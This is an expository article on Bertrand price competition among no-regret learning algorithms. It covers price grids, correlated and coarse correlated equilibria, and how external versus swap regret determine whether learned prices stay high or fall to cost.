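# Bertrand price competition between learning algorithms: price grids, equilibrium outcomes and convergence

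## The pricing game, the price grid and the meaning of learning

Bertrand competition is an economic model in which firms that sell the same good compete by setting prices, and all customers buy from the cheapest firm. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand introduced it in 1883 in a critique of Antoine Augustin Cournot, whose earlier theory had firms choose quantities. Economists usually analyse the model by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of prices at which no firm can gain by changing only its own price. This assumes that the firms know one another's costs and the demand for the good, and can work out the equilibrium in advance.

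Much online pricing is instead done by software that learns through trial and error. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to price about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015, and a count of 185 pricing algorithms offered by more than 130 companies in 2021. A seller who uses such software typically starts with little information about rivals or customers, tries out prices, and shifts towards those that have been profitable. Whether this process ends at the equilibrium prices depends on the learning rule, the number of firms and the list of prices they can choose from.

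### The game

There are $n \geq 2$ firms, and firm $i$ has a constant marginal cost $c_i$, the cost of supplying one more unit. The firms simultaneously choose their prices $p_i$ from a finite list, the price grid. The grid is usually equally spaced, for instance $\{1/k, 2/k, \ldots, 1\}$ for some whole number $k$. A grid is arguably more realistic than a continuum because real prices come in cents, and it suits learning algorithms that choose among finitely many actions. A demand function $D(p)$ gives the quantity customers buy at price $p$, and it never rises as $p$ rises.

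The lowest posted price is the transaction price. The firm that posts it serves the whole market, and firms tied for lowest share the market equally. If $m$ firms post the lowest price, firm $i$ earns

$$u_i(p_1,\ldots,p_n)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(p_i-c_i)\,D(p_i)}{m} & \text{if } p_i=\min_j p_j,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2025) settles ties by a random draw, which gives the same profit on average. A firm that prices below its own cost loses money only if it sells.

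Economists call this way of dividing customers all-or-nothing demand. Under smooth demand, the usual assumption for goods that differ, a firm with a slightly higher price loses only some of its customers. Total demand is a separate matter, and two cases will recur. With fixed demand, $D(p)=1$, customers buy one unit in total at any price up to 1, so a monopolist would charge 1. The game is then a reverse first-price auction, where the lowest price wins instead of the highest bid. With linear demand, $D(p)=1-p$, a monopolist without costs would charge 0.5 and earn 0.25.

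### Undercutting and the Bertrand paradox

Suppose two firms with the same cost both charge a price well above it and split the market equally. If one cuts its price slightly, it serves the whole market at almost the same margin and nearly doubles its profit. The other firm can then do the same, and the incentive to undercut disappears only when the price has fallen to cost. When firms have no costs, face demand $1-p$ and may choose any price between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium is for both to charge 0, as Ahunbay and Bichler note, so even with only two sellers, neither makes a profit.

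Firms often charge well above marginal cost, and economists call this mismatch with the model the Bertrand paradox. Maiti and colleagues cite several studies that explain it by limited capacity, differences between products, customers who must search for prices or know them only imperfectly, collusion, and repeated interaction between firms. High prices in an actual market are weak evidence against the model, because it does not cover markets with any of the first three conditions. Laboratory experiments are a better test, because the experimenter controls costs and demand. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists five studies of Bertrand pricing, from Fouraker and Siegel (1963) to Fonseca and Normann (2012), that found less competitive behaviour and higher profits in markets with two sellers.

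Theories of learning belong with the last explanation on that list, repeated play. A classical result, the folk theorem, shows that sufficiently patient firms can sustain high prices in an endlessly repeated game by punishing anyone who undercuts. Theories of learning do not need such threats, and describe what happens when each firm merely tries to do well against the prices it faces.

### Equilibria on a small grid

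A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per firm, in which no firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may be a single price or a lottery over prices. On a price grid, a firm cannot undercut a rival by an arbitrarily small amount. It must go at least one full step lower, and when prices are near cost, one step is a large part of the margin.

Suppose firms have no costs and choose prices from 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. If all firms charge 0, each earns 0. A firm that raises its price sells nothing and still earns 0, so this is an equilibrium. At higher common prices, the only deviation worth checking is a cut of one step. The table compares a firm's profit from keeping the common price with its profit from undercutting.

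| Common price | Two firms, fixed demand: stay / undercut | Three firms, fixed demand: stay / undercut | Two firms, demand $1-p$: stay / undercut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 / 0 | 0.033 / 0 | 0.045 / 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.067 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.105 / 0.16 |

With two firms and fixed demand there are three equilibria, at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The one at 0.2 is an equilibrium only because undercutting to 0.1 halves a firm's margin and doubles its sales, which leaves its profit unchanged. Adding a third firm removes this equilibrium, because a firm that stays at 0.2 then gets a third of the market instead of half. Demand that falls with the price also removes it, because undercutting then brings in extra customers. In general, with fixed demand and no costs, $n$ firms can all charge the $j$-th price above zero in equilibrium only if $j-1 \leq j/n$.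 This allows $j=2$ for two firms but only $j=1$ for any larger number. Some of the convergence theorems discussed later change exactly at the borderline case of two firms and fixed demand.

The equilibrium also depends on whether the grid contains a price equal to cost. Bichler and colleagues study demand $1-p$ on grids that start above cost. They prove that if the steps are no larger than the lowest margin, the only equilibrium is for every firm to post the lowest price. Under that demand, removing the price 0 from the grid above would leave 0.1 as the only equilibrium price.

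Letting firms randomize over prices does not raise equilibrium prices any further. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that when two firms with fixed demand and no costs choose prices from the grid $\{1/k,\ldots,1\}$, no Nash equilibrium puts positive probability on prices above $2/k$. To see why, let $j/k$ be the highest price that either firm ever posts, and suppose $j$ is at least 3. If the rival sometimes posts $j/k$ too, a firm at $j/k$ earns more by moving down one step, because it collects $(j-1)/k$ in those rounds instead of half of $j/k$, and $j/k$ earned nothing in all other rounds. If the rival never posts $j/k$, that price never sells, and the firm would do better at $1/k$. So $j/k$ cannot be part of an equilibrium. For a good with a top price of one dollar and prices in cents, the equilibrium price is therefore at most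 two cents above cost, and the Bertrand paradox holds on a grid as it does on a continuum.

A price is supra-competitive if it is above the highest Nash equilibrium price of the one-shot game. On the small grid with two firms and fixed demand, that means a price of 0.3 or more. Many theorems use a much stricter definition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use the term only for prices that remain a constant fraction of the monopoly price however fine the grid becomes. Maiti and colleagues define a "high" transaction price in a similar way, by its markup over cost. Neither definition requires an agreement between the firms.

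### Regret

Now let the firms play the game for $T$ rounds. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, argues against assuming that players reach a Nash equilibrium in each round, because no known algorithm finds one in reasonable time for general two-player games, and if algorithms cannot find one, people cannot either. This argument has less force here, since anyone who knows the costs and the demand can solve the pricing game on paper. The stronger reason not to assume equilibrium is that sellers lack this information. Hartline replaces equilibrium play with a weaker standard of competence, low regret, which a firm can meet with simple algorithms.

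External regret is what a firm would have gained by posting the single best fixed price in every past round. Write $p_i^t$ for firm $i$'s price in round $t$ and $p_{-i}^t$ for the prices of all the others. Then

$$R_i(T)=\max_{q}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(q,p_{-i}^t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(p_i^t,p_{-i}^t).$$

Swap regret is the most the firm could have gained in hindsight by replacing every occurrence of each price it used with a price of its choice, possibly the same one. For example, it might replace every 0.6 with 0.5 and leave every 0.2 unchanged. In the formula, $\phi(p_i^t)$ replaces $q$, and the maximum is over all maps $\phi$ from the grid to itself. These include the maps that send every price to a single fixed price, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. An algorithm has no external regret, or no swap regret, if the corresponding quantity divided by $T$ tends to zero (or below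 it) whatever the rivals do.

Both definitions of regret hold rivals' prices fixed at their past values, even though a price cut might have led rivals to cut as well. A firm can therefore have no regret and still earn much less, or much more, than it would have under some other policy.

A small example shows how the two kinds of regret differ. Two firms without costs face fixed demand on the grid from 0 to 1, and both repeatedly post the cycle 0.2, 0.2, 0.6. They tie in every round, so each firm earns 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5 per cycle. If one firm had posted 0.5 throughout, it would have sold nothing in the first two rounds and earned 0.5 in the third, the same total. No other fixed price would have earned more than 0.4, so external regret is zero. But if the firm had kept its 0.2s and replaced only the 0.6 with 0.5, it would have earned 0.7, so its swap regret is 0.2 per cycle. A fixed price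 of 0.5 misses this gain because the firm would also have to post it when its rival posts 0.2, and would lose every customer in those rounds.

Low external regret is not hard to achieve, but it requires chance. Hartline shows that an opponent who can predict the learner's choice can always make that choice worthless and the alternatives valuable. Any deterministic algorithm, including the natural rule of picking whatever has earned most so far, can therefore end up with regret that never fades. Exponential weights, a standard randomised algorithm, gives each price a probability that grows exponentially with the total profit it would have earned to date. With $K$ available prices and profits between 0 and $h$, a suitably tuned version has an expected regret per round of at most

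$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{T}}.$$

With the small grid's 11 prices and profits of at most 1, the bound is about 0.031 after ten thousand rounds and 0.003 after a million. Low swap regret is harder to achieve, but Hartline describes a construction by Blum and Mansour that converts any algorithm with no external regret into one with no swap regret.

### From regret to equilibrium

Regret is a property of one firm's record. When all firms have low regret, their joint record must satisfy inequalities that define two weaker notions of equilibrium.

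Let $\sigma$ be a joint distribution of prices, that is, a probability for each combination of prices that the $n$ firms might post. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the firms' prices may be correlated. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no firm gains by switching to one fixed price:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}[u_i(p_i,p_{-i})]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}[u_i(q,p_{-i})]\quad\text{for every firm } i \text{ and every price } q.$$

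It is a correlated equilibrium (CE), a notion due to the game theorist Robert Aumann, if no firm gains by any price-by-price replacement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}[u_i(p_i,p_{-i})]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}[u_i(\phi(p_i),p_{-i})]\quad\text{for every firm } i \text{ and every map } \phi.$$

Bichler and colleagues describe both using a mediator who draws a combination from $\sigma$ and privately recommends to each firm its part. In a CE, a firm still wants to follow its recommendation after hearing it. In a CCE, the firm must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation.

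The empirical joint distribution of prices, which gives each of the $T$ rounds weight $1/T$, links learning to equilibrium. Under this distribution, a firm's expected gain from switching to the fixed price $q$ equals the average extra profit per round it would have earned by always charging $q$. If every firm's external regret per round is at most $\varepsilon$, the distribution therefore satisfies all the CCE inequalities up to an error of $\varepsilon$, and it approaches the set of CCEs as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The same argument, with maps in place of fixed prices, shows that the distribution approaches the set of CEs as swap regret per round goes to zero.

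The regret bound determines the speed of the approach. With an exponential-weights bound, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) concerns algorithms whose total regret stays below a fixed limit however long they play against one another. The error then falls in proportion to $1/T$, so the same reduction takes only ten times as many rounds.

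Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE. In a Nash equilibrium, each firm uses only prices that are best replies to the others' strategies. Because the firms randomise independently, a firm learns nothing about the others' prices from its own draw, so it cannot gain by replacing the price it drew. The second inclusion holds because the replacement maps considered in a CE include those that always choose the same price. Both inclusions can be strict, even on the small grid with two firms and fixed demand. If a public coin toss decides whether both firms post 0.1 or both post 0.2, the result is a CE but not a Nash equilibrium, because the prices are correlated. The cycle 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 gives a distribution in which both firms post 0.2 with probability two thirds and both post 0.6 with probability one third. This is a CCE but not a CE, and its average transaction price of 0.33 is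 above every Nash equilibrium price. Finer grids allow CCEs with far higher average prices.

### What firms see, and what it means to converge

Regret compares a firm's actual profit with the profit it would have earned at prices it did not post. Whether the firm can calculate its regret depends on its information. Under full feedback, it learns after each round what every price on the grid would have earned, for example because it knows the demand function and observes all rival prices. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the profit of the price it posted. If it posts 0.5 and sells nothing, it knows that someone was cheaper, but not whether 0.4 would have been low enough.

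Bichler and colleagues regard bandit feedback as the natural assumption for large online marketplaces, where many substitutes compete and a seller rarely knows the demand or all its rivals' strategies. The definition of regret and its consequence for the joint record are the same in both cases. Some bandit algorithms also achieve no external regret, such as Exp3, a version of exponential weights that estimates the profits it does not observe. They have to keep trying prices to learn about them, which takes time and reduces profit.

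Convergence also has more than one meaning, and the same paper distinguishes two. Both are defined relative to a target set of price combinations, such as the Nash equilibria. Play converges in time average if the share of rounds spent in the target set tends to one. It converges in the last iterate if the probability of being in the target set in the current round tends to one. For example, two firms might both post the equilibrium price of 0.1 in every round except the perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), when both post the monopoly price of 1. After a million rounds they have left the equilibrium only a thousand times, and the share of such rounds tends to zero, so play converges in time average. It does not converge in the last iterate, because the firms return to the monopoly price at every perfect square.

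In a third, weaker kind of convergence, the distribution of past play approaches the set of CCEs or CEs. The distribution need not settle on any one member of the set, and prices may cycle forever, as in the repeating sequence 0.2, 0.2, 0.6.

### Why a regret guarantee does not pick the outcome

A regret guarantee rules out every long-run distribution outside the corresponding set. This is enough to predict low prices if the set is small and all its members have low prices, but a large set leaves many outcomes possible. Maiti and colleagues show that, for two firms, the guarantee alone cannot rule out any distribution in the set. For every CCE, there are two algorithms with no external regret whose joint play converges to it, and for every CE, there are two with no swap regret whose joint play does the same.

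The construction gives each algorithm a script, a list of price pairs in which every pair appears in proportion to its probability in the chosen equilibrium. For a game of $T$ rounds, the script has at most $\sqrt{T}$ entries, and the firms run through it repeatedly. If the rival departs from the script, the algorithm switches permanently to a standard no-regret method. The equilibrium inequalities keep regret low while both firms follow the script, and the no-regret method keeps it low after a departure. The guarantee therefore holds against any rival, which is all the definition requires. Two firms could post the prices 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 in a repeating cycle indefinitely, and an auditor who measured only their external regret would find nothing wrong with either.

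Such firms hardly learn in the ordinary sense. Their scripts have to match from the first round, so the arrangement looks more like a prior agreement. The construction is not evidence that an algorithm in actual use would behave this way. Maiti and colleagues give the same caution about their own existence theorem for high prices, and add that conclusions about a particular learner need assumptions about how it explores prices and updates its choices over time.

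## What low external regret allows: high prices and how they fade with more firms

Two firms that post the cycle 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 have no external regret, and their average transaction price is 0.33. They can earn about twice as much on the same small grid, again with no costs and fixed demand, if in every 20 rounds both post 0.4 seven times, 0.6 six times and 1 seven times. They tie in each round, so each firm earns 7 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.5 = 6.7 over the 20 rounds. The table shows what either firm would have earned by posting a single fixed price while its rival's prices stayed the same.

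| Fixed price | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit over 20 rounds | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

No fixed price earns 6.7, so this schedule is a CCE. Its average transaction price is 0.67, more than three times the highest Nash equilibrium price of 0.2.

High and low fixed prices both fail. A firm that always posts 0.9 wins the whole market in the seven rounds at 1 but sells nothing in the other thirteen. A firm that always posts 0.3 sells in every round but collects only 0.3, even when its rival charges 1. This result depends on prices varying across rounds. If both firms posted 1 in every round, each would earn 0.5 per round, and a firm that switched to a fixed price of 0.9 would earn 0.9.

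### The most that firms can earn with fixed demand

On a very fine grid, a simple formula gives the best schedule of this kind. Let all $n$ firms post the same random price $X$ in each round, with

$$\Pr(X\geq p)=\frac{B}{p}\qquad\text{for } B\leq p\leq 1.$$

The price is never below $B$, and it equals the top price of 1 with probability $B$. A firm that switches to a fixed price $p$ between $B$ and 1 sells only when $X$ is at least $p$, so it earns at most $p\times B/p=B$. A price below $B$ always sells but earns less than $B$, so no fixed price earns more than $B$.

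The average price is the area under the curve $\Pr(X\geq p)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X]=B+\int_B^1\frac{B}{p}\,dp=B\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{B}\right).$$

Each firm receives an $n$-th of this. The distribution is a CCE if that share is at least $B$, which means that $1+\ln(1/B)\geq n$, or

$$B\leq e^{-(n-1)}.$$

The average price rises with $B$, so the firms earn most when $B$ equals this limit. For two firms, the limit is $B=1/e\approx 0.37$. Each firm then earns 0.37 per round, and together they earn 74 per cent of what a monopolist would make. They never charge less than 0.37, and they charge the monopoly price in 37 per cent of rounds. On the same grid, firms in a Nash equilibrium never charge more than two steps above cost.

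No other CCE gives the firms a higher total profit. Maiti and colleagues prove that, when costs are equal, every CCE can be converted into one with the same total profit in which all firms post identical prices in each round. They shuffle the firms' roles at random, which evens out the profits, and then lower every price to the lowest one posted in that round. The transaction price stays the same, and no deviation becomes more profitable.

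It is therefore enough to check distributions with a common price. Let $U$ be each firm's profit. A firm that always posted a price just below $p$ would win the market whenever $X\geq p$, so in a CCE $\Pr(X\geq p)$ can be at most $U/p$. It also cannot exceed 1. Adding up these limits over all prices gives

$$nU=\mathbb{E}[X]\leq U\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{U}\right),$$

and hence $U\leq e^{-(n-1)}$, the profit that the distribution above achieves.

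A coarser grid changes the maximum profit only slightly. With the ten prices 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, the same constraints allow each of two firms a profit of at most 0.366, compared with 0.368 in the limit. Maiti and colleagues computed the best common-price CCE for every grid size from 10 to 100 prices and observed that each firm's share of monopoly profit appears to converge to $1/e$. The derivation above explains this limit for fixed demand.

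### Demand that falls with the price

In the earliest result of this type, Uri Nadav and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2010 that a CCE with high profits exists when two firms face linear demand and can set any price on a continuum. Bichler and colleagues later found the same numerically on a price grid.

Ahunbay and Bichler give an explicit example for two firms without costs and demand $1-p$. Both firms post the same random price, with probability density $1/\sqrt{p}$. The paper prints the range of prices as 0 to 1/2, but over that range the density integrates to 1.41. It integrates to one on the range from 0 to 1/4, and with this correction each firm earns

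$$\int_0^{1/4}\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{2}\,dp\approx 0.0354,$$

instead of the printed 0.0825. The best fixed price earns $\max_p\,p(1-p)(1-2\sqrt{p})\approx 0.0331$, as the paper states, so the corrected distribution is still a CCE, though by a narrow margin. It is also a much milder case of high prices than the printed profit suggests. The average price is only 0.083, when a monopolist would charge 0.5, and the firms together earn 28 per cent of monopoly profit.

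They could earn far more, and to find the maximum we can label each price by the profit it would bring a monopolist, as a fraction of the monopoly profit. Under linear demand, the price 0.5 gets the label 1, and the price 0.1 gets the label 0.36. In units of monopoly profit, a firm that undercuts its rivals at a price labelled $y$ earns $y$, and one that ties with them earns $y/n$. These are the payoffs of the game with fixed demand, so the same solution applies with labels in place of prices. Prices above the monopoly price do not help the firms, because they bring in less and leave more room for undercutting. Each of two firms can therefore earn $1/e$ of the monopoly profit, or 0.092. Their common price then varies between 0.10 and 0.50, with an average of 0.30.

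The relabelling works whenever profit rises continuously up to the monopoly price. This explains why Maiti and colleagues saw the same approach to $1/e$ when they repeated their computation with linear, quadratic and exponential demand and with several cost levels.

On a grid, demand may drop sharply from one price to the next, and profit need not rise smoothly. Maiti and colleagues prove a weaker bound that holds for every demand function that never increases with price. Two firms with equal costs always have a CCE in which each earns at least $1/(4e^2)$ of the monopoly profit, about 3.4 per cent. They also prove a version for unequal costs.

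Their construction adapts the distribution $B/p$. Let $s_i=(i/k-c)\,D(i/k)$ be a monopolist's profit at the $i$-th price, $S_i$ the highest such profit at any price up to the $i$-th, and $s_{\max}$ the monopoly profit. Set $B=s_{\max}/(2e^2)$. If the first price above cost already brings a monopolist at least $B$, both firms simply post it. This is a Nash equilibrium, and each firm earns at least $B/2$. Otherwise, both post a common random price with

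$$\Pr(X\geq i/k)=\frac{B}{S_i}$$

from the first price at which $S_i$ reaches $B$ up to the monopoly price. A fixed price $i/k$ then earns at most $s_i\times B/S_i\leq B$, as before.

It remains to show that each firm earns at least $B$ by following the schedule. Moving up one step on the grid at most doubles the markup and never increases demand, so profit at most doubles. A monopolist's profit at the lowest price in the schedule is therefore at most $2B$, and it must still grow by a factor of at least $e^2$ to reach its level at the monopoly price. Each new high is also at most twice the profit at the price just before it, so the sum over the schedule is within a factor of two of the integral that produced the logarithm under fixed demand. The logarithm of $e^2$ is 2, so after accounting for the factor of two and the equal split of the market, these steps contribute at least $B/2$ to each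 firm. The top price contributes another $B/2$.

This bound is about an eleventh of $1/e$, and the gap comes from the proof method. With fixed demand, no costs and 100 prices, each firm earns 0.12 under the construction, while no fixed price earns more than 0.07. On grids of up to 14 prices, the same construction has both firms post the lowest price, which meets the bound only because one step on such a coarse grid is a sizeable fraction of the monopoly price. The theorem is valuable because it shows that high prices under low external regret do not depend on a convenient choice of demand function.

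### Why more firms bring prices down

With $n$ firms, a firm that follows the schedule gets only $1/n$ of the market, while a firm that undercuts gets all of it. To deter undercutting, the average price must be at least $n$ times what the best fixed price would earn. The ratio of the average price to those earnings is $1+\ln(1/B)$, which grows only logarithmically as the range of prices widens. Each additional firm therefore forces the lowest price in the schedule, $B$, down by a factor of $e\approx 2.7$.

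The table gives the resulting profits for fixed demand, no costs and a very fine grid. The last column shows Maiti and colleagues' upper bound on total profit.

| Firms | Profit per firm, $e^{-(n-1)}$ | Total profit, $n e^{-(n-1)}$ | Upper bound, $n e^{1-n/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.09 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
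| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.18 |

In full, the bound states that in any CCE on a grid of at least five prices, total profit is at most

$$\frac{4D(c+1/k)}{k}+n(1-c)\,D(c+1/k)\,e^{1-n/2}.$$

The bound holds for every demand function that never increases with the price. For fixed demand, it is informative only with six or more firms, because total profit can never exceed 1 anyway. Maiti and colleagues derive it from the same limit on $\Pr(X\geq p)$ as above, but allowing for the grid introduces a factor of two that halves the exponent. The first term comes from the grid and does not shrink as firms enter. Every firm posting the first price above cost is a Nash equilibrium with a small positive profit. On a grid of 100 prices, that profit is 0.01 in total, which is more than $n e^{-(n-1)}$ once there are eight firms.

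Their computations agree with the steeper rate. On a grid of 100 prices with two to ten firms, the highest profit per firm in a common-price CCE falls exponentially with the number of firms and is negligible beyond five. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan showed a similar decay for auctions in 2016, and Collina and colleagues extended the result to pricing with fixed demand in 2025. Low external regret can therefore explain the Bertrand paradox in markets with two or three sellers, but not in markets with many.

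This conclusion assumes that regret has vanished, and in a crowded market even a little regret makes a large difference. Suppose each firm's regret per round is at most $\varepsilon$. A fixed price may then earn up to $U+\varepsilon$, and the condition on profits becomes

$$nU\leq (U+\varepsilon)\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{U+\varepsilon}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, one per cent of the monopoly price, the highest possible total profit for two firms rises only from 0.74 to 0.75. For five firms it rises from 0.09 to 0.20, and for ten firms from 0.001 to about 0.10. The exponential-weights guarantee takes a long time to rule out such outcomes. With 100 prices, the bound on regret falls to 0.01 only after about 184,000 rounds, or 21 years for a seller who changes prices once an hour.

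### Learners with the same guarantee and different prices

All the high-price distributions above require the firms to change prices together. If two firms drew their prices independently from the best distribution for fixed demand, any fixed price between 0.37 and 1 would still earn 0.37, but the firms would earn only 0.30, because they would often both post 1 and split the market when either could earn more by slightly undercutting the other. Each would have a regret of about 0.07 per round. High prices without regret therefore require coordination, and learning algorithms with no other means of communication can coordinate only through the shared history of play.

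Some algorithms do coordinate in this way. The scripted learners of the previous section can reproduce any CCE between two firms, and Monnot and Piliouras (2017), in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, show that such learners exist for any finite game with any number of players. Monnot and Piliouras also construct, for any $\varepsilon>0$, algorithms whose average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ against every opponent and which converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium when they play one another. The players first try all combinations of actions, then use their actions as a code to tell each other their payoffs. After that, they compute an equilibrium and play it while testing whether the others do too. In the pricing game, these algorithms would end up pricing near cost, even though their regret guarantee is essentially the same as that of learners that keep prices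 at three quarters of the monopoly level.

Simulations of standard algorithms are more informative than either construction. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, simulated multiplicative weights (another name for exponential weights) and follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to each price's total past profit and picks the price with the highest result. They used a standard test case from research on algorithmic collusion, a market with smooth demand, two firms and a grid of 15 prices. Over a million rounds, both algorithms settled at the competitive equilibrium. Q-learning, which also takes the future consequences of a price into account, reached higher prices in the same market.

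Nisan and Zerah then proved that low external regret alone could not explain the competitive result. In their version of the market, a firm charging $p_1$ against a rival charging $p_2$ sells to a fraction $e^{-p_1}/(e^{-p_1}+e^{-p_2})$ of customers. The only Nash equilibrium price is 2, yet for any higher price there is a CCE in which both firms always charge at least that much. The firms mostly post one price and occasionally a much higher one, with frequencies chosen so that the two prices contribute equally to profit. For instance, both might post 10 in ten rounds out of eleven and 100 in the eleventh, each earning 100 over the eleven rounds. No fixed price would do better for either firm, since the best one, about 95, would earn roughly 94 in the round at 100 and almost nothing in the others.

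The proof makes the extreme assumption that customers buy at any price, so the monopoly price is infinite. In the simulated market, customers could decline to buy, and the theorem does not establish how high prices in a CCE could go there. In the game with all-or-nothing demand, by contrast, high-price CCEs exist under every demand function. The regret guarantee of exponential weights would therefore allow the firms to keep most of the monopoly profit in that game, so if the algorithm reaches low prices there, the cause must be how it responds to past profits.

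## What low swap regret rules out: prices forced down to cost

Two firms that both post 0.4 in seven of every 20 rounds, 0.6 in six and 1 in the other seven have no external regret, and each earns 6.7 over the 20 rounds. But their swap regret is large, because a firm that replaced 0.4 with 0.3, 0.6 with 0.5 and 1 with 0.9 would have undercut its rival by one step in every round and earned 7 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.9 = 11.4. Two firms with low swap regret therefore cannot keep to this schedule or, if their costs are equal, to any other schedule of high prices.

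### Building a learner with low swap regret

Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, assemble such a learner from ordinary ones. On a grid with $N$ prices, the firm runs $N$ copies of an algorithm with low external regret, such as exponential weights. Each copy belongs to one price and learns what the firm should have posted instead of it. A round has four steps:

1. The copy for price $i$ produces probabilities $q_{i1},\ldots,q_{iN}$ for the prices that should replace $i$.
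2. The firm finds probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_N$ that these replacements leave unchanged, so that $p_j=\sum_i p_i q_{ij}$ for every price $j$.
3. The firm draws its price from $p$.
4. It observes what every price would have earned, and passes these profits to the copy for price $i$ after multiplying them by $p_i$.

Suppose there are only two prices. The copy for the low price keeps it with probability 0.8 and moves to the high price with probability 0.2, while the copy for the high price moves to the low one with probability 0.6. The firm then posts the low price with probability 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. A solution always exists, because $p$ is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain that moves between prices with probabilities $q_{ij}$.

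The second step makes the guarantee work. Because the replacements leave $p$ unchanged, the firm's expected profit in each round equals the sum of what the copies earn on their scaled profits. The copy for price $i$ has low external regret, so it earns nearly as much as it would have by always choosing $\phi(i)$, whatever the map $\phi$. Let $u^t(j)$ be the profit that price $j$ would have earned in round $t$, and $R_i$ the external regret of copy $i$. Adding up the copies gives

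$$\sum_{t}\sum_i p_i^t\,u^t(\phi(i))-\sum_t\sum_j p_j^t\,u^t(j)\;\leq\;\sum_i R_i .$$

The left side is the gain from the map $\phi$, so the firm's swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets.

With good algorithms for the copies, this sum is of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, compared with $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for external regret alone. The firm therefore needs about $N$ times as many rounds to reach the same regret per round. If the constants in the exponential-weights bound carried over, a firm with 100 prices would need 18.4 million rounds to guarantee a swap regret of 0.01, instead of 184,000 for external regret. Blum and Mansour show that, in general, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to the number of actions when the opponent reacts to the learner's past choices. They also adapt the method to bandit feedback, where the best bound they cite, due to Gilles Stoltz,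 multiplies the number of rounds by a further factor of $N$.

Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* proposes a rule called regret matching that needs no copies. Suppose the firm last posted price $j$. For every other price $k$, it calculates how much more it would have earned per round, on average, if it had posted $k$ each time it posted $j$. It switches to each price that would have earned more with probability equal to that gain divided by a constant $\mu$, and otherwise stays at $j$. The constant must be large enough that the firm always has some chance of staying.

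In the cycle 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 with $\mu=20$, a firm that has just posted 0.6 would have earned 0.2 more in a third of all rounds by posting 0.5 instead, an average gain of 0.067 per round. Posting 0.4 would have gained half as much. The firm therefore moves to 0.5 with probability 0.33 per cent, to 0.4 with probability 0.17 per cent, and otherwise posts 0.6 again. A firm that has just posted 0.2 stays there, because posting 0.1 would have doubled its sales but halved its margin, leaving its profit unchanged.

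Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every player uses this rule, the distribution of past play converges to the set of CEs with probability one. The proof relies on all players using the rule. They also give a variant whose guarantee holds whatever the rivals do. In this variant, the player draws its next action from the stationary distribution of its own switching probabilities, much as in Blum and Mansour's second step.

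### Why every correlated equilibrium has prices near cost

The joint record of two learners with no swap regret approaches the set of CEs, so their long-run prices depend on what that set contains. Maiti and colleagues prove that when two firms have the same cost $c<1$, each earns at most

$$\frac{D(c+1/k)}{k}$$

in every CE, under any demand function that never increases with price. This is the profit of a single firm that serves the whole market at one step above cost.

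Suppose a mediator recommends a price to each firm. Assume that customers still buy at $c+1/k$, since otherwise no firm can make a profit. No firm sells below cost in a CE, because it could avoid the loss by charging $c$. If one firm charges $c$, so does the other, because otherwise the first could make a profit by charging $c+1/k$ instead. So a firm told to charge more than $c$ knows that its rival's price is also above $c$, and that it would make a profit at $c+1/k$.

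The rest of the argument resembles the one for Nash equilibria. Let $h$ be the highest price that the mediator recommends to either firm, and suppose it is $j\geq 3$ steps above cost. If the rival is always cheaper when a firm is told to post $h$, the firm sells nothing at that price and would do better at $c+1/k$. If the rival sometimes posts $h$ as well, the firm gains by moving down one step, since the whole market at a margin of $j-1$ steps earns more than half the market at a margin of $j$. So $h$ is at most two steps above cost. The argument does not work for external regret, which compares a firm's prices only with posting one fixed price in every round, and not with changing the price only when the firm would have posted $h$.

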